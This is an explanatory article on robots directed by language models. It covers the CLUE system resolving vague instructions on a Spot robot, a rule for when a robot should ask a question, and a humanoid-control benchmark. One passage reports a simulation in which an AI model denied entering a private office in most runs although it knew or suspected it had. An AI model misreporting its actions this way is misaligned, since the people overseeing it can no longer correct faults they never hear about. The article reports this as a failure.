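The information missing from an instruction is often in the robot's surroundings. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, September 2026) presents CLUE, a system that searches for this information. CLUE runs on Spot, a four-legged robot that can also grasp objects. In one task, a person asks the robot to find the barrel with the hazardous contents, without saying where the barrels are or what makes one hazardous.

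As the robot moves, it builds a map that it can search with words. A language model, GPT-5.1, keeps a written list of confirmed facts, hypotheses and remaining uncertainties, and uses it to choose the next action. If a search for "red backpack" finds nothing, the model can try "backpack" and then "bag". In the barrel task, the robot went to three candidates and found that one wasn't a barrel. The other two were under tarpaulins, so it pulled them off, read the signs underneath and identified the barrel with dangerous chemicals.

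Ravichandran and colleagues gave the robot 15 tasks, indoors and outdoors, and tried each once. CLUE completed 13. The same robot completed 14 when given step-by-step directions, so lacking them made very little difference, although one trial per task is too few to distinguish 13 from 14. A version that used its first search of the map without checking the result completed only 3.

A system that built a detailed map in advance, captioning every object it saw before it knew the task, completed two of the nine laboratory tasks, compared with seven for CLUE. Its captions were too general, and it couldn't look under a tarpaulin. Because all these systems received the same instructions, the difference in results strongly supports treating an instruction as a starting point.

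CLUE's inspection makes the person wait longer but requires no effort from them. Its tasks took 223 seconds on average, compared with 175 with full directions. Inspection mainly resolves vagueness about which object the person means and where it is. The instruction still sets the goal because it determines what is relevant in the scene, and the scene supplies the details.

CLUE can still misread a request. When someone asked for something to carry a robot outside, it suggested a packing box instead of a cart. It also assumes that nothing else in the scene changes and that a camera can supply the missing information, so it could find out how full a cup is, but not how hot the person likes their coffee.

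### Asking the person

For facts that only the person knows, the robot has to ask. CLUE's list of actions doesn't include this, though other systems do it. Suppose that a robot's best guess is right with probability p, that a wrong guess costs L, and that a question costs c in time and annoyance. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × L > c

With two similar cups on the counter, the robot may be 90% sure which one the person wants. If bringing the wrong cup counts as a loss of 5 and asking a question as a loss of 1, the expected loss from guessing is 0.5, so the robot should guess. If there is a 1% chance that the lid is loose and the coffee will scald someone, and that counts as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 10, so the robot should ask or check the lid.

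The rule works only if the robot's probabilities are roughly right, because a robot that is confidently wrong about the lid won't ask. A robot also can't ask about a hazard it hasn't thought of. And there isn't always time to ask, since a person in the robot's path may trip over it before they can answer whether it should go round them.

A good question can take the person only a few seconds to answer, and the answer is another instruction, so language is still constraining the behaviour. Saved corrections and inspection matter because they reduce the number of questions needed, and twenty would be too many for a cup of coffee.

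Questions and corrections also depend on honest reports from the robot, since a person can't correct a fault she doesn't hear about. In the simulations that Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed to expose failures, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected it had.

### A humanoid that practises

A robot can also collect its own evidence before the job starts. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes in different scenes. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice.

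Given one-line goals such as "carry the box from the table to the shelf", GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra always succeeded at playing a requested melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor belt.

This is a large change from July, when Berman and colleagues concluded that language models couldn't control a humanoid without a pretrained policy to handle its joints. The tests used different tasks and tools, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) shows the same trend. It ranks general-purpose language models first and second on its index of robot-control benchmarks, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

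The result is evidence that a short sentence can direct a body with many joints. The model's knowledge and its five rounds of practice filled in what the goal left out. The practice took no effort from the person, although in a real kitchen it would take time and might break things.

In some tasks, the models' skill was still the limit. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The instruction "Put the dish from the table into the dishwasher rack" is already clear, so adding words to it would probably not help much.

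Other tasks had limits that the one-line goal didn't state. The humanoid could spill at most 5% of the water when pouring it through a coffee dripper, but up to 20% when watering plants. The words "pour" and "water" don't imply either number. A robot can learn such a limit through practice if it finds out which attempts were acceptable, as AMP1 did with the Mahjong tile. In a home, a person would have to tell the robot when it had spilled too much.
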